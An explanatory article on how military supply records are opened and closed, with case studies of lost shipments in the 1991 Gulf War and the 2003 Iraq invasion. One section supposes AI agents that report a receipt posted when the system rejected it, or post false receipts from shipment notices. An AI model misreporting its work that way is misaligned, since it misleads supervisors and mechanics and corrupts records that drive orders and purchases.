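# Military supply records and shipment tracking when AI agents mark work complete

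## How a military supply record is opened, updated and closed

Armed forces keep supply records to show what their units have ordered, what suppliers have shipped, what has arrived and what is fit for use. A large force holds too much stock in too many places for anyone to check it all in person, so commanders, storekeepers and mechanics plan from the records and go to the shelf only when they need an item. The records usually match the stock, but sometimes a mechanic sees the alternator for a broken truck listed as received, goes to the parts room and finds it isn't there. The entry looks the same on screen whether a warehouse up the road recorded the arrival there or a clerk typed the wrong order number, trusted the label on a box that held a different part, or recorded the delivery from a shipping notice alone.

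How far the mechanic can trust the entry depends on who or what made it and whether anyone had the goods in front of them at the time. This is harder to judge when the entry comes from an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, including tools that change records. Following one US Army requisition for that alternator from the broken truck to the closed order shows how often the answer changes even without an agent.

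### The order

A requisition is a unit's formal order for an item, tracked from request to receipt under one document number. Army units create requisitions in the Global Combat Support System–Army (GCSS-Army), which holds supply, maintenance, property and financial data together. It is the Army's system of record for unit supply, meaning the database the Army treats as authoritative for supply data. A separate system is the system of record for year-end financial reporting, and Williams (2014), in *Army Sustainment Command's role in replacing the Standard Army Retail Supply System*, advises staff to reconcile the two from time to time.

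The mechanic's shop enters a request for the part against the truck's work order. According to Talleyrand's *GCSS–Army Materiel Management* (2012), the unit's budget officer and a materiel manager in the brigade support battalion must then approve the request, which becomes a purchase order. A manager one level higher sees the order only if it triggers a rule, such as one on price, quantity or sensitive items. Williams counts eight such checks. These people judge whether the need is genuine and the money is available, and they have no reason to look at an alternator.

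The document number has fourteen characters. The first six identify the ordering activity, the next four give the date and the last four are a serial number, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Requisitioning* (2025), a chapter of the manual that governs supply messages across the US services. A requisition prepared on 7 October 2026 has the date 6280, meaning day 280 of a year ending in 6. The order also carries a priority from 01 to 15, which combines the unit's standing importance with the urgency of its need. For the most urgent class, the commander must personally certify that the unit cannot perform its mission without the item.

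The order goes first to the supply support activity, the Army warehouse that receives, stores and issues parts for the units around it. If that warehouse has no alternator, the requisition passes to a wholesale source of supply. The ordering side now needs a due-in, a record of a quantity ordered but not yet received. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Materiel Receipt Acknowledgement* (2022) requires a due-in for requisitions that wholesale stock will fill.

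### Status, shipment and the journey

The source of supply replies with supply status, which the Defense Logistics Agency's *Status Reporting* (2024) defines as information about action taken on goods not yet shipped. According to the reference site LogTool, code BA means that the supplier is processing the item for release and shipment, and BB means that the supplier has back-ordered it against stock still due in. The Defense Automatic Addressing System, the central system that routes the messages, sometimes generates the status itself after checking the item's identification. A supplier can send BA based on its recorded stock balance, without anyone checking that the item is physically there.

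Next the supplier sends a release order to a depot, where a person usually handles the alternator for the first time since the mechanic asked for it. If the bin is empty, the depot can deny the order. If the part is there, the depot ships it and returns a release confirmation, and a shipment status follows. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLMS Introductory Training* lists the messages in that sequence. The shipment status gives the date the shipper released the goods to the carrier and a transportation control number, which identifies the shipment, whereas the document number identifies the order.

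The two numbers can soon differ. On its way overseas, the alternator may pass through a consolidation point, where workers pack many orders into one load. The consolidation point issues its own shipment status, and the leading transportation control number in it may differ from the original. The Defense Logistics Agency tells receiving units not to change the quantity they expect because of this second message. Systems that cannot handle passive radio tags, which draw their power from the device that reads them, may ignore the message.

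From here on the load has a movement record, with entries for loaded, departed, arrived and delivered. Drivers, terminal staff or scanners supply them. What they observe is usually a container or a pallet, and the contents come from the packing data. In-transit visibility, the ability to say where a shipment is and what is in it between origin and destination, therefore rests on two kinds of evidence: a sighting of the container, and trust in whoever filled it. (Asset visibility is the wider ability to say what stock exists, where, and in what condition.)

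When the pallet reaches a theatre hub, the distribution centre for an area of operations, the movement record can correctly show an arrival even though the unit has received nothing. Under Navy procedure, a processing centre ashore sends one status code when goods for a ship reach the centre and another when it has delivered them. If a supplier asks about an order that the ship has not yet picked up, the ship answers with a code that keeps the order open, and the supplier asks again 45 days later. The Defense Logistics Agency allows up to six such answers.

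### Receipt, acknowledgment and closure

When the alternator reaches the supply support activity, a soldier or civilian there enters a receipt, which later entries depend on. The receipt records that the goods have arrived at the receiving unit, along with their quantity and condition. In GCSS-Army, this step is called "Post Goods Receipt", according to course material from Barton Community College, which also has a slide on physical versus virtual receiving.

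By this point someone at the warehouse should have seen the goods, but how closely they look varies. The most detailed rules cover wholesale depots. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Materiel Receipt* (2024), depot staff inspect kind, count and condition. But checking the kind can mean matching the paperwork to the package label, and for most newly bought items staff do not verify the part number on the item itself. They may also create the receipt by editing the advance notice of what should arrive. This saves typing, but a receipt that nobody has checked will then match the order exactly.

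Depots also treat posting a receipt and storing the goods as separate steps. They have five business days to post the receipt and seven or ten calendar days, depending on where the goods came from, to store the goods. Between the two steps, the depot may fill urgent orders from the goods in process, while routine orders wait for proof of storage. A depot record can therefore correctly show an item as received for several days before it is stored.

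The part still has to reach the mechanic. *Explaining Stocks Requirements and Fulfillment*, a training page from SAP, which makes the software GCSS-Army runs on, shows that the supplying unit posts a goods issue and the requesting unit posts a goods receipt. Between the two entries, the alternator may be in a truck or on a loading dock. Williams explains that the Army also manages the warehouse's stock and the motor pool's stock as separate accounts. The warehouse's account can therefore list the part as "received" while the motor pool's parts room is empty, which is probably the most innocent explanation of the mechanic's trouble.

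The receiving unit also sends the supplier a receipt acknowledgment, within five business days of arrival, to confirm that it has recorded the receipt. If nothing arrives, the unit must report that 12 days after release to the carrier for destinations in the continental United States, and 29 or 76 days after release for destinations overseas, depending on the transport category. The acknowledgment repeats the receipt and involves no new inspection of the goods. The services may let an intermediate level of supply acknowledge on the user's behalf, or let the central routing system generate the message from a copy of the receipt. A unit that has acknowledged in error does not correct the acknowledgment, but notes the error in any discrepancy report it files on the shipment.

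Normally, the receipt clears the due-in, the acknowledgment satisfies the supplier, and the order closes. If the supplier receives no acknowledgment, it sends a follow-up after 17, 34 or 81 days, allows ten more days for a reply, and may then close the order administratively under status code D9. The Defense Logistics Agency acknowledges the risk "involved in assuming receipt" and excludes controlled items, such as classified or sensitive goods, from this procedure. For all other items, a closed order can mean either that the unit has the part or that nobody answered the follow-up. The unit must consult its finance staff before it clears a due-in by any route other than a receipt, and must keep a record for auditors.

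### The work order

The truck has its own record, a maintenance work order, which is opened when someone finds a fault. The work order then shows when the part is ordered and fitted, when the inspection is done and when the job is closed. Evidence for the later entries has to come from someone working on the truck or from a test of it, because supply records don't show whether a received alternator has been fitted or whether it charges the battery.

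The document number links supply records to maintenance records. In the paper system that *Repair Parts Procedures* describes, if the vehicle could still run, the unit entered the number on a form listing uncorrected faults. If it could not, the unit kept the daily inspection form open until the parts came. Software now handles much of this link, but the link can still fail. In a change request to DPAS, a Defense Department property system, users asked for the part-received date in the maintenance inquiry to match the warehouse receipt date. DPAS's *Assignment of Orphan Status and Shipping Translations* (2025), a Marine Corps request, concerns status and shipping messages that arrive when no due-in (a record of an expected delivery) exists. The system sets these messages aside as exceptions, and users can't see the inbound shipment unless they search for the message.

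GCSS-Army has had similar problems. The U.S. Army's *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts* reports that maintenance leaders found current orders tied to document numbers from 2015 or 2017, which warehouse staff then had to find and clear. The leaders also found parts that had sat in one status for weeks, although they normally allowed two weeks for the whole ordering process. *Defense Logistics*, a 2021 review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that soldiers credited GCSS-Army with improving supply during operations, but that it did not work where network connections were poor.

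### Inventory position and the next order

Supply records also drive purchases. Software that replenishes stock works from the inventory position:

inventory position = stock on hand + stock due in − orders owed to customers

For example, a warehouse with a target of 100 alternators might have 30 on hand, 40 due in and none owed to customers. Its inventory position is 30 + 40 − 0 = 70, so the software orders 100 − 70 = 30. If the software ignored the 40 due in, it would order 70, and the warehouse would end up with 140.

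The new order brings the due-in to 70 and the position to 100. When the first 40 alternators arrive, the receipt moves them from due-in to on-hand, leaving 70 on hand, 30 due in and the position still at 100. If a clerk deletes the due-in for those 40 instead of recording the receipt, the position falls to 60 and the software orders 40 more. The formula uses only the entries and doesn't require anyone to check the shelf. Bad receipts therefore waste money as well as time. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2005) warned that they distort on-hand balances and lead to unnecessary purchases.

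### What changes when an agent posts the entry

A language model can help with these records without changing them. It can look up a document number, summarise a month of overdue deliveries, or draft a receipt for a clerk to approve. A clerk who knows that no truck came that day can still catch an error in the draft. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) describes a lookup tool, the chatbot that the Army added to the GCSS-Army help desk in April 2026. Soldiers and civilians ask it how to do something in the system and get an immediate answer.

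Once an entry is posted, other people and programs act on it. The due-in clears, the acknowledgment may go out automatically, and the next reorder calculation uses the new balance. Software has made entries in supply records for decades. The routing system, for example, generates an acknowledgment only after a supply system has sent it a receipt, and an auditor can inspect that fixed condition. An AI agent, by contrast, may choose its entry after reading a carrier's email, a shipment status or a note from the hub, and it may mistake any of these for proof that the part has reached the unit.

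The agent's claim, the record and the stock can then disagree. For example, the agent may report that the alternator's receipt was posted when the software rejected the entry and the due-in is still open. This is a false success, an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. Anyone who opens the database can catch it. The record itself can also be wrong. If the alternator is on the shelf but nobody has posted a receipt, the agent follows the record and reports that the part is still due in, so the mechanic keeps waiting for a part that is already in stock.

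A false receipt, one recorded for goods that have not reached the place the record names, is harder to detect. The agent reads that the pallet has reached the theatre hub and posts a receipt at the supply support activity. It then truthfully reports that it has posted the receipt, so a supervisor who compares the report with the database will find that they match. The supervisor will learn that the alternator is missing only when someone checks the shelf.

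## The 1991 Gulf War: containers nobody could identify

In the Gulf War of 1990–91, goods for US forces often reached Saudi Arabia without anyone recording their arrival, which is the opposite problem to a false receipt. Units went without parts that were sitting in a port, and some ordered the same parts again. GAO, then the General Accounting Office, investigated soon after the fighting at the request of Senator Carl Levin.

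### The build-up

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the US deployment to Saudi Arabia began five days later. US personnel had unloaded 576 ships and 10,002 aircraft by March 1991, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1991), a review of the Saudi ports. The ships and aircraft carried about 4 million short tons of equipment and supplies, most of which came through the seaports of Ad Dammam and Al Jubail and the airport at Dhahran.

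In the first three months the military "pushed" supplies into the theatre. Planners calculated what a division or corps would need and shipped it without waiting for requisitions, so units had no orders to check the goods against when they arrived. US Central Command, which ran the operation, sent combat units ahead of support units to deter an Iraqi attack on Saudi Arabia. A small group of logisticians had to receive the cargo, supply the troops already there and arrange food, water and shelter. The logisticians who reached Dhahran airport in August brought five forklifts.

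Port officials usually knew when a ship would arrive but had only a general idea of its cargo. They might know that it carried rations, for example, but not which type. Some ships came with incomplete manifests or mislabelled containers. At Dhahran, staff usually learned what a shipment contained only after they had unloaded it. Some units still in the United States or Europe had redirected their orders to Saudi Arabia, and their supplies arrived before they did. Airport staff didn't know when those units would come or where they would be based, so the supplies piled up until the units landed.

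Records also fell behind when units did collect their goods, because some combat units took equipment and left for the desert before storekeepers could record the receipt. GAO found that storage and retrieval began to improve in November 1990, when support units arrived and the push phase ended.

### "General cargo"

A container saves time if it stays shut from packing until it reaches the user. *Containerization* (Bishop, 1993), a study by an Army officer, reports that crews unloaded container ships in one or two days during the build-up, while ships carrying loose cargo took an average of four. Keeping that advantage requires someone at the port to know where each closed container should go.

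GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that the documents for many containers described the contents only as "general cargo". Port workers had to open these containers, typically 40 feet long, to find out what they held and who should get them. This slowed the port while more ships were arriving. Transport units already lacked the people and equipment to clear the docks, and thousands of containers accumulated. New arrivals buried the earlier ones, which were often among the last to leave.

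Better labels would have spared the port workers much of this, but some containers would still have waited because there were too few trucks. The Army was supporting bases hundreds of miles from the seaports and relied heavily on borrowed and hired vehicles, many with foreign civilian drivers.

Once workers had identified the goods, someone still had to tell the unit that had ordered them. GAO found that there was no procedure for documenting the arrival of supplies, and that in most cases the ordering unit received no notice. Sometimes another unit took the goods without signing for them. The original order then remained open, and no entry showed that the goods had reached the country or that another unit was using them.

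The poor descriptions had several causes. Units packed their own containers at short notice, often with little experience, and did not list the contents in detail. According to Bishop, most depots followed the standard transport procedures correctly, but those procedures did not require the item-by-item detail that people in the theatre needed. Depots also filled containers with goods for several units to save space, so someone had to open and sort them before delivery.

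*So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt, 1995), an official history of the US Transportation Command, describes dozens of transport systems that could not exchange data. An Air Force unit had a control number for tracking its cargo through the airlift system. If the cargo went by sea in a container, the Military Traffic Management Command, which arranged the shipping, gave it a new number that was hard to match to the old one. The unit could therefore be unable to find its shipment even with a valid order number.

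Slow and inaccurate data entry made matters worse. Matthews and Holt say both problems arose because no one in the Defense Department controlled the tracking process, so no one was accountable for mistakes. They call the military's in-transit visibility during the war "virtually nonexistent". Sending a ship's manifest to Saudi Arabia required a connection of 20 to 30 minutes, which the military data lines there could not sustain. Bishop writes that couriers often carried the manifests on floppy disks instead.

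### The missing aviation parts

Army aviation units in the theatre reported a shortage of key repair parts. The item managers responsible for supplying those parts, at the Army Aviation Systems Command in the United States, told GAO that the theatre had an ample supply. But nobody could locate the parts or move them to the units that needed them.

Both accounts could be true. The units were describing their own shelves, while the item managers were describing stock across the whole theatre, probably from records of what the depots had shipped. A part could have travelled from the depot to Ad Dammam and still not have reached the helicopter that needed it. No arrival record connected the shipment with the unit's order.

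GAO did not say which parts were missing or how many, but a made-up example shows the effect on the inventory position. Suppose an aviation unit normally keeps ten fuel pumps, has none left and has ten on order. Its position is:

0 on hand + 10 due in − 0 owed to customers = 10

The software correctly orders nothing, because the ten pumps are in a container at the port. But the helicopters still can't fly, and after several weeks without news, the maintenance officer orders ten more. The position rises to 20, although the unit needs only ten. If the officer places the second order by telephone, outside the ordering system, the position on the screen may stay at 10 while twenty pumps are on their way. One unit that operated Patriot missiles told GAO that it had telephoned supply staff in the United States directly for scarce items.

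Army officials confirmed to GAO that units were requisitioning items already in the theatre that nobody could find. The Air Force's inspector general, whom Matthews and Holt quote, similarly concluded that customers had lost confidence in the sealift system and ordered the same item several times in several ways. In the fuel pump example, the ordering formula works properly, but the officer overrides it because a due-in is no use to a mechanic if nobody knows where the goods are.

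Higher up the supply chain, the Army's materiel management centre in Saudi Arabia also could not see what units and divisions had in stock. Its officials told GAO they were "operating in a vacuum" when deciding how much to order. They could not readily move a spare pump between units because they didn't know which unit had one.

GAO did not count the duplicate orders, so its reports don't show how much those orders cost. The duplicates certainly took up scarce space on ships and aircraft. In its history of the war, the Defense Logistics Agency puts the backlog of air cargo at Dover Air Force Base in December 1990 at 7,000 tons, almost six times what the military's whole airlift could carry. The agency attributes the pressure to units wanting everything they ordered as quickly as possible, and does not separate repeat orders from first orders.

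A false receipt produces the opposite error. If someone had recorded the ten pumps as received while they were still at the port, the unit's records would have shown ten on hand and none due in. The position would again have been 10, so the software would have ordered nothing. But the order would have looked complete, and the supplier would have had no reason to ask about it. The orders in 1991 stayed open, and anyone who looked could see that something was wrong.

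### The return journey

The ground war began on 24 February 1991 and ended within 100 hours. The United States had prepared for a much longer fight, so it had to send back large quantities of unused supplies. By April 1992, officials estimated that about 35,000 containers had returned to the United States and Europe and about 400 had yet to return.

The President wanted the troops out quickly, and many units packed in a hurry. GAO reports that they usually did not inventory their goods or document and seal their containers. Some left their supplies for other units to pack, without recording who owned them or where they should go. Thousands of containers were at sea or in Saudi ports when the war ended, and the military sent them back unopened, with no return documents.

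At US ports, military teams had to open most of the containers and search for any sign of which unit owned the contents. Each commercial container had a number on the outside so that its owner could track it, but units had often painted their own names over the number or covered the whole container in desert camouflage. Ships' manifests also listed some containers that were not aboard and omitted others that were.

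The Army already had rules against much of this, requiring every container to have a packing list, a load diagram, and shipping labels on the outside. It had no guidance specifically for bringing a force home, but it expected units to follow the ordinary rules. GAO's staff saw hundreds of containers without shipping labels firsthand at a military port and a supply depot in California, which makes this some of the strongest evidence in the 1992 report.

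#### Late fees

The military leased containers from commercial carriers and owed late fees when it kept them too long. Officials at the Military Traffic Management Command expected these fees to average about $1,500 per container on the return journey:

35,000 containers × $1,500 = $52.5 million

Defense Logistics Agency officials thought total fees, including those for the outward journey, could exceed $150 million, which would put the fees for the build-up at nearly $100 million or more. These were forecasts, and the final bill may have been lower. The Army Audit Agency was reviewing the carriers' invoices and had found excessive charges. Bishop, citing a briefing by an Army general, adds that 5,200 leased containers were still unaccounted for a year after the war.

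#### Losses nobody could calculate

Normally a depot receives notice of what a unit is sending back. The notice creates a due-in, a record of the expected delivery that staff can compare with what arrives. In 1991 and 1992 the depots got no reliable notice. One carrier began delivering only on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, so staff knew which days to expect containers but not how many would come or what would be in them. They had to count every item before entering it in the records.

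Until they did, item managers could not see the goods and might buy more of the items already on their way back. Officials at the Army's tank command tried to allow for the returns when they planned purchases, but in the three cases GAO examined, actual receipts exceeded the expected returns by 7 to 550 percent. At the high end, a manager who expected 100 parts would have received 650.

A missing due-in also makes theft and loss hard to detect. XVIII Airborne Corps officials said they had never received about 50 of their containers. Shipping officials suspected that some had gone to a depot by mistake, that the corps had written down some numbers wrongly, and that other goods had been repacked and sent home in different containers. Units of the 82nd Airborne Division were certain they had packed items that were now missing, but they had made no packing lists and could not tell exactly what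 was gone. GAO thought it unlikely that anyone would ever settle the matter.

Central Command officials told GAO in 1991 that there were no notable thefts at the Saudi ports, in warehouses or on the roads. By the time of the 1992 report, Army criminal investigators had several open cases involving stolen goods, including entire full containers. The earlier assurance may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence, because staff who don't know what a container held when it arrived can't tell whether anything is missing.

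### How units kept their equipment running

The lost shipments did not stop the military from fighting. In April 1991 a GAO team visited units still in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain and found that personnel had obtained the parts they needed and kept readiness high, meaning that most of their equipment was usable. These findings, in GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Logistics* (1991), are much more favourable than those in the 1992 report.

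Air Force aircraft averaged 93 percent readiness, and Marine units estimated theirs at 90 to 95 percent. Most major Army weapon systems were at 90 percent or above when the ground war began, although VII Corps's Chinook helicopters were at 75 percent. All nine Army units that GAO visited had run short of repair parts, so they swapped parts with other units, rebuilt old ones and bought replacements from local suppliers. Marines took parts from vehicles that were already awaiting repair. The Air Force moved a crashed F-4 fighter to Bahrain and used its parts as spares for the F-4s based there.

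Some Air Force units sent people to the airfields at Dhahran and Riyadh to collect parts as they landed. By January 1991 the Air Force also had a central computer system that could locate spare parts at individual units within 24 hours. This largely solved the problem of finding spares, but mechanics could still wait weeks for trucks and aircraft to bring them across Saudi Arabia.

The readiness figures show that people could make up for poor records for a while. The services supplied those figures, which cover a short war that began after months of preparation without an Iraqi attack. GAO noted that the campaign did not test whether the supply system could sustain a long fight. Some workarounds would probably have become harder as the fighting continued, since a broken truck has only so many parts to strip. One field artillery unit moved so often that its parts arrived after it had left,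 and nobody forwarded them. It found other parts and completed its mission, but it could have had more trouble finding them in a longer campaign.

GAO did no audit work in Southwest Asia for the 1992 report. It relied on Army auditors, the Army's lessons-learned centre and interviews in the United States, so the report's account of the "general cargo" labels on the outward journey is second-hand. The 1991 port review provides some independent support, because GAO staff toured the Saudi ports and heard similar complaints about labels and manifests from people working there. But they arrived at the end of March, after the worst congestion, and did not visit the forward bases.

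The Defense Department accepted that it had kept inadequate control of the returning goods. It also told GAO that, since the audit, it had regained accountability for nearly all goods returned from Southwest Asia. That is plausible, because the depots were counting the containers' contents item by item. But the counts couldn't show what had gone missing on the way, because in many cases nobody had listed what was packed.

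### The promised tracking system

The department told GAO that it expected the same problems in future conflicts unless it could keep better track of its goods. It promised a standard, automated system for documenting and tracking shipments anywhere in the world, but the system was still a concept in September 1992. Some services and agencies could already track part of their own cargo, and the new system would make the information available to every unit, commander and manager who needed it.

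The department was also considering placing supply depots closer to the fighting and running them as part of the wholesale system. Wholesale managers had been unable to see or control billions of dollars' worth of supplies held at large desert bases. Officials thought forward depots would reduce repeat orders from units and unnecessary purchases by item managers.

The Transportation Command's contribution was the Global Transportation Network, a database that would combine movement records from military and commercial systems. By the end of the war the command had a prototype, which it used to list troops returning home. General Hansford Johnson, who led the command, told Matthews and Holt that the network would let everyone in the system know the same thing at the same time. That would help a unit whose cargo had changed numbers on the way, but it would help much less if someone had listed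 the container as "general cargo", because everyone would see the same useless description.

Johnson said the military's existing deployment planning system was only as good as the data people put into it. In November 1990 Major General Malcolm Armstrong, then working for the Joint Staff, had warned that the new systems would probably disappoint commanders unless the Transportation Command gained authority to enforce common data standards, training and careful data entry in peacetime. Bishop reports that limited testing of the network began in February 1993 and revealed problems connecting it to other systems.

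The Defense Logistics Agency and the Transportation Command were working on radio tags to track items in transit, but the war began before the tags were ready. In 1995 the Defense Department set up an office for automatic identification technology to correct the problems GAO had described, according to Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system*. When US forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they again lost track of their supplies.

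## The 2003 invasion of Iraq: $1.2 billion shipped and not acknowledged

US forces invaded Iraq from Kuwait on 19 March 2003, and the Army's 3rd Infantry Division fought 400 miles to Baghdad in 21 days. In its after-action report, the division credited the victory to "brute force logistics" and wrote that many of its units had run dangerously low on ammunition, fuel and water. Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003) quotes the division on its "extreme anxiety that failure might arrive at any moment".

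Spare parts fared worse than most supplies. According to a military review that GAO cites, the first shipment took nearly two weeks to reach the combat units and was too small for a division in battle. The Marine Corps called its distribution of repair parts a "near-complete failure". Many of the complaints were the same as in 1991, although the military now had radio tags, scanners and software to track cargo.

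### The stockyard in Kuwait

GAO began a review in April 2003, briefed a House subcommittee in November and published its observations in December. It found hundreds of pallets and containers backed up at distribution points because transport was short and staff could not tell what was where. Units that could not track their orders reordered the items or bypassed the supply system. Mechanics stripped parts from other vehicles when the Defense Department had none in stock or nobody could find the ones it had. GAO expected late fees on leased containers and replacing lost ones to cost millions of dollars.

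GAO's staff saw many acres of surplus goods at the theatre distribution centre in Kuwait. Units leaving Iraq had sent back hundreds of pallets, containers and boxes without content lists or shipping papers. Usable parts were mixed with broken ones, some containers were still unopened, and some items seemed to be deteriorating in the desert. A mechanic in Iraq could have been waiting for a part in one of those boxes, with no record showing it was there.

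GAO called these observations preliminary and had not verified all its data. Its staff visited Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar but not Iraq, so it had first-hand evidence about the stockyard but relied on interviews and the services' own reviews for its account of the front line. Defense officials generally agreed with the observations and said they already knew of the problems.

### What the $1.2 billion measures

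The best-known finding is that Army activities in the theatre acknowledged receiving $1.2 billion less in goods than suppliers had recorded shipping to them. Route Fifty's *GAO briefs lawmakers on Iraq battlefield logistics troubles* left out the acknowledgment and described a gap between what the Army shipped and what units received, which makes it sound as if $1.2 billion of goods never arrived.

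A made-up example shows why the two statements differ. Suppose a depot ships ten engines worth $100,000 each, and no acknowledgment comes back for any of them:

- Three are in a container in Kuwait, waiting for a truck.
- Four are in the division's warehouse, where a clerk has recorded the receipts, but the messages to the supplier have failed.
- Two are already in vehicles, because mechanics fitted them before anyone recorded their arrival.
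- A thief has taken one.

The gap between shipments and acknowledgments is $1 million, but the loss is $100,000. Six of the ten engines have reached the people who ordered them. The gap would still be $1 million if all ten had been stolen.

GAO found signs of most of these situations in 2003. The backlog shows that many goods were still on their way, and Army officials told GAO that vehicles and expensive communications and computer equipment had disappeared from distribution points in Kuwait. Army officials also said poor communications were a major factor in the $1.2 billion gap, according to GAO's longer report of April 2005. Poor communications could have kept clerks from transmitting receipts they had recorded.

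The 2005 report adds a second factor, the unit address codes that begin each document number. Suppliers use them to decide where to send the goods and whom to bill. Many units left some of their people at home, so the military issued about 10,000 new codes for the parts that deployed. Staff had to update each computer system by hand, and some of the data they entered was wrong. Some units also received codes that were inactive or already belonged to someone else. If a depot shipped goods under one code and the unit recorded them under another, the shipment could look unacknowledged even though the unit had the goods.

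GAO did not say how much of the $1.2 billion came from each cause, or how much the Army had actually lost. Later GAO testimony repeats the total as an example of the harm done by poor asset visibility. *Testimony of Vice Admiral Keith W. Lippert* (Lippert, 2004), in which the director of the Defense Logistics Agency answered GAO's findings before Congress, does not mention the figure. No public breakdown seems to have followed.

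The $1.2 billion figure also excludes items that were never shipped because the requisition didn't reach a supplier. The 3rd Infantry Division's supply activities received only about 2,500 of the more than 10,000 items they requisitioned between August 2002 and September 2003, and division officials blamed communication problems between computer systems.

The $1.2 billion discrepancy is therefore good evidence that the Army did not know what its units had received, but weak evidence of how much it had lost. Staff could have eliminated the whole discrepancy by recording receipts from the shipping notices, without getting any more parts to vehicles.

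### Why the radio tags did not find the goods

The tags used in 2003 carried a list of the contents of a container or pallet and transmitted it continuously. Staff could read the list with a handheld scanner or have a fixed one pick it up as the cargo passed. US Central Command required tags on shipments to and within the theatre whenever feasible.

Officials told GAO that only about 30 percent of the pallets and containers entering the theatre had tags. This was an estimate, because nobody had compiled the data. Some shippers had no tags, some had staff who did not know how to use them, and some had incompatible computer systems. Most shippers were also outside Central Command's control, and some Army officials said the command had no authority over how the Army shipped and tracked its goods.

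The scanners had problems of their own. GAO's staff visited a port in Bahrain that had none. In Kuwait, where the heat and dust were hard on electronics, an Army assessment found only half of the scanners it inspected in working order. If tagged pallets passed working and broken scanners equally often, the share of all pallets detected at any one scanner would have been:

30% with tags × 50% of scanners working = 15%

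This is only a rough guide, because a pallet might pass several scanners and the Army had not inspected every scanner. But it shows how two partial failures could leave most of the cargo untracked.

Some tags held incomplete data, so even after a successful scan, staff at the distribution centre had to open the shipments and sort them. A scan in Kuwait also did not prove that a pallet had reached a unit in Iraq.

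Orders were as hard to track as cargo. Marines at the front and Marine logistics units in the rear used different versions of their supply software, which could not exchange requisitions. The Marines sent their orders by email and satellite phone instead. The orders got through, but the units that placed them could not look up their status, so many ordered again. The duplicates may have added cargo to a distribution system that was already overloaded.

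Army supply activities sent data by radio, and some soon moved out of range during the advance. Others lacked equipment or had to share too little network capacity with other users in the theatre. The Defense Department had a system called Joint Total Asset Visibility, but a study by the contractor SAIC found that it could not show commanders what they needed. Officials in the theatre told GAO they knew of no joint system that tracked goods from the factory to the soldier.

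Lieutenant General Claude Christianson, the Army's logistics chief, told Congress in March 2004 that the services needed to connect their existing systems rather than add new ones, according to Nextgov's *General calls for logistics architecture* (2004). Better connections would have helped the Marines with their orders but done little for the 70 percent of pallets and containers that arrived without tags. Lippert told the same hearing that his agency was now tagging all its containers and air pallets for Central Command, but that the tags would be useful only with enough equipment, clear procedures and trained people in the theatre.

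### Seven items that ran short

Even a good tracking system can't find a part that doesn't exist. GAO chose nine items that people had reported as scarce for its 2005 report and examined whether troops had actually run short of them, and why. It confirmed shortages of seven. Because GAO picked items with a history of complaints, this proportion doesn't show how common shortages were across all supplies.

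The table gives one measure of each shortage. The figures for orders, stock and production are worldwide, although the troops in Iraq had priority.

| Item | Size of the shortage | Causes GAO identified |
|---|---|---|
| Generators for amphibious assault vehicles | 140 shipped, 15 reported received | Distribution |
| Track shoes for Abrams tanks | 23,462 ordered in April 2003, against a monthly forecast of 11,125 | War reserves, forecasts, funding |
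| Lithium batteries | 330,600 ordered in April 2003, 114,772 produced | War reserves, forecasts, funding, late purchasing |
| Tyres for five-ton trucks | 505 in the Army's stock in August 2003, about 4,800 ordered a month | War reserves, forecasts, funding, distribution |
| Ready-to-eat meals | Some Army units within about two days of running out | Forecasts, distribution |
| Body armour plates | 108,808 ordered in March 2003, 31,162 produced | Late purchasing, distribution |
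| Armoured Humvees | 5,330 of 8,105 required vehicles in the region by September 2004 | Late purchasing |

The generators are the clearest case of goods missing from the records. The amphibious vehicle, which the Marines used as an armoured troop carrier, cannot operate without its generator. Neither GAO nor the Marine Corps could find the other 125 generators in the supply system. To keep other vehicles running, the Marines stripped parts from about 40 that were already out of action.

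The battery shortage had a different cause. In April 2003, orders exceeded production by more than 200,000 batteries, a gap that even perfect records would not have closed. The Army had planned a war reserve, a stock set aside in peacetime for the start of a war, of 180,000 batteries for the first 45 days. Actual demand over the first two months was nearly 620,000.

Much of the error came from how the Army forecast demand. Its computer model assumed that future demand would be similar to the monthly average over the previous 24 months, which is reasonable in peacetime. But most tanks had driven much less in the two years before early 2003 than they would in an invasion, and the model had no setting for war. Managers therefore made their own estimates, often without knowing how large the force would be or how long it would fight. The Army had also not updated its war reserve requirements since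 1999.

Funding also arrived late. In October 2002, the Army Materiel Command, which buys the Army's spare parts, calculated that it needed authority to spend $4.8 billion, but it had $2.9 billion. It took nearly six months to get close to the amount it had asked for, and by then it had raised its estimate to $5.6 billion. The Defense Logistics Agency could ask the Defense Department's comptroller directly for more money and usually got an answer within days.

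For body armour, GAO found problems with both production and tracking. A Central Command paper reported that about 1,500 protective plates had been lost because shipments were poorly tracked in transit. The production shortfall was much larger, with orders in March exceeding that month's output by more than 77,000 plates. Factories lacked the materials to catch up, and not all troops in Iraq had armour until January 2004.

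GAO could not find a case in which the new chemical protection suits were unavailable, but many troops believed there were too few, partly because distribution was so poor.

The effect of the real shortages is harder to establish, because the military's readiness records conflicted. In their monthly reports, battalions of the 4th Infantry Division listed about 84 percent of their Bradley fighting vehicles as fit for their missions in July 2003. In a review written the following year, the division put the figure for the same period at 32 percent and blamed a shortage of track shoes and suspension parts. GAO did not settle which figure was right.

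### Trucks, people and records

Staff often could not move goods that had reached Kuwait, even when they knew where the goods were. The command responsible for logistics in Kuwait told GAO that it had needed 930 light-to-medium and medium trucks when combat began, and had 515. At one point, 1.4 million ready-to-eat meals were waiting for transport at a port in the region. Drinking water still took up more than 60 percent of the theatre's trucks after 45 days of fighting, and planners prioritised water, food, fuel and ammunition over spare parts.

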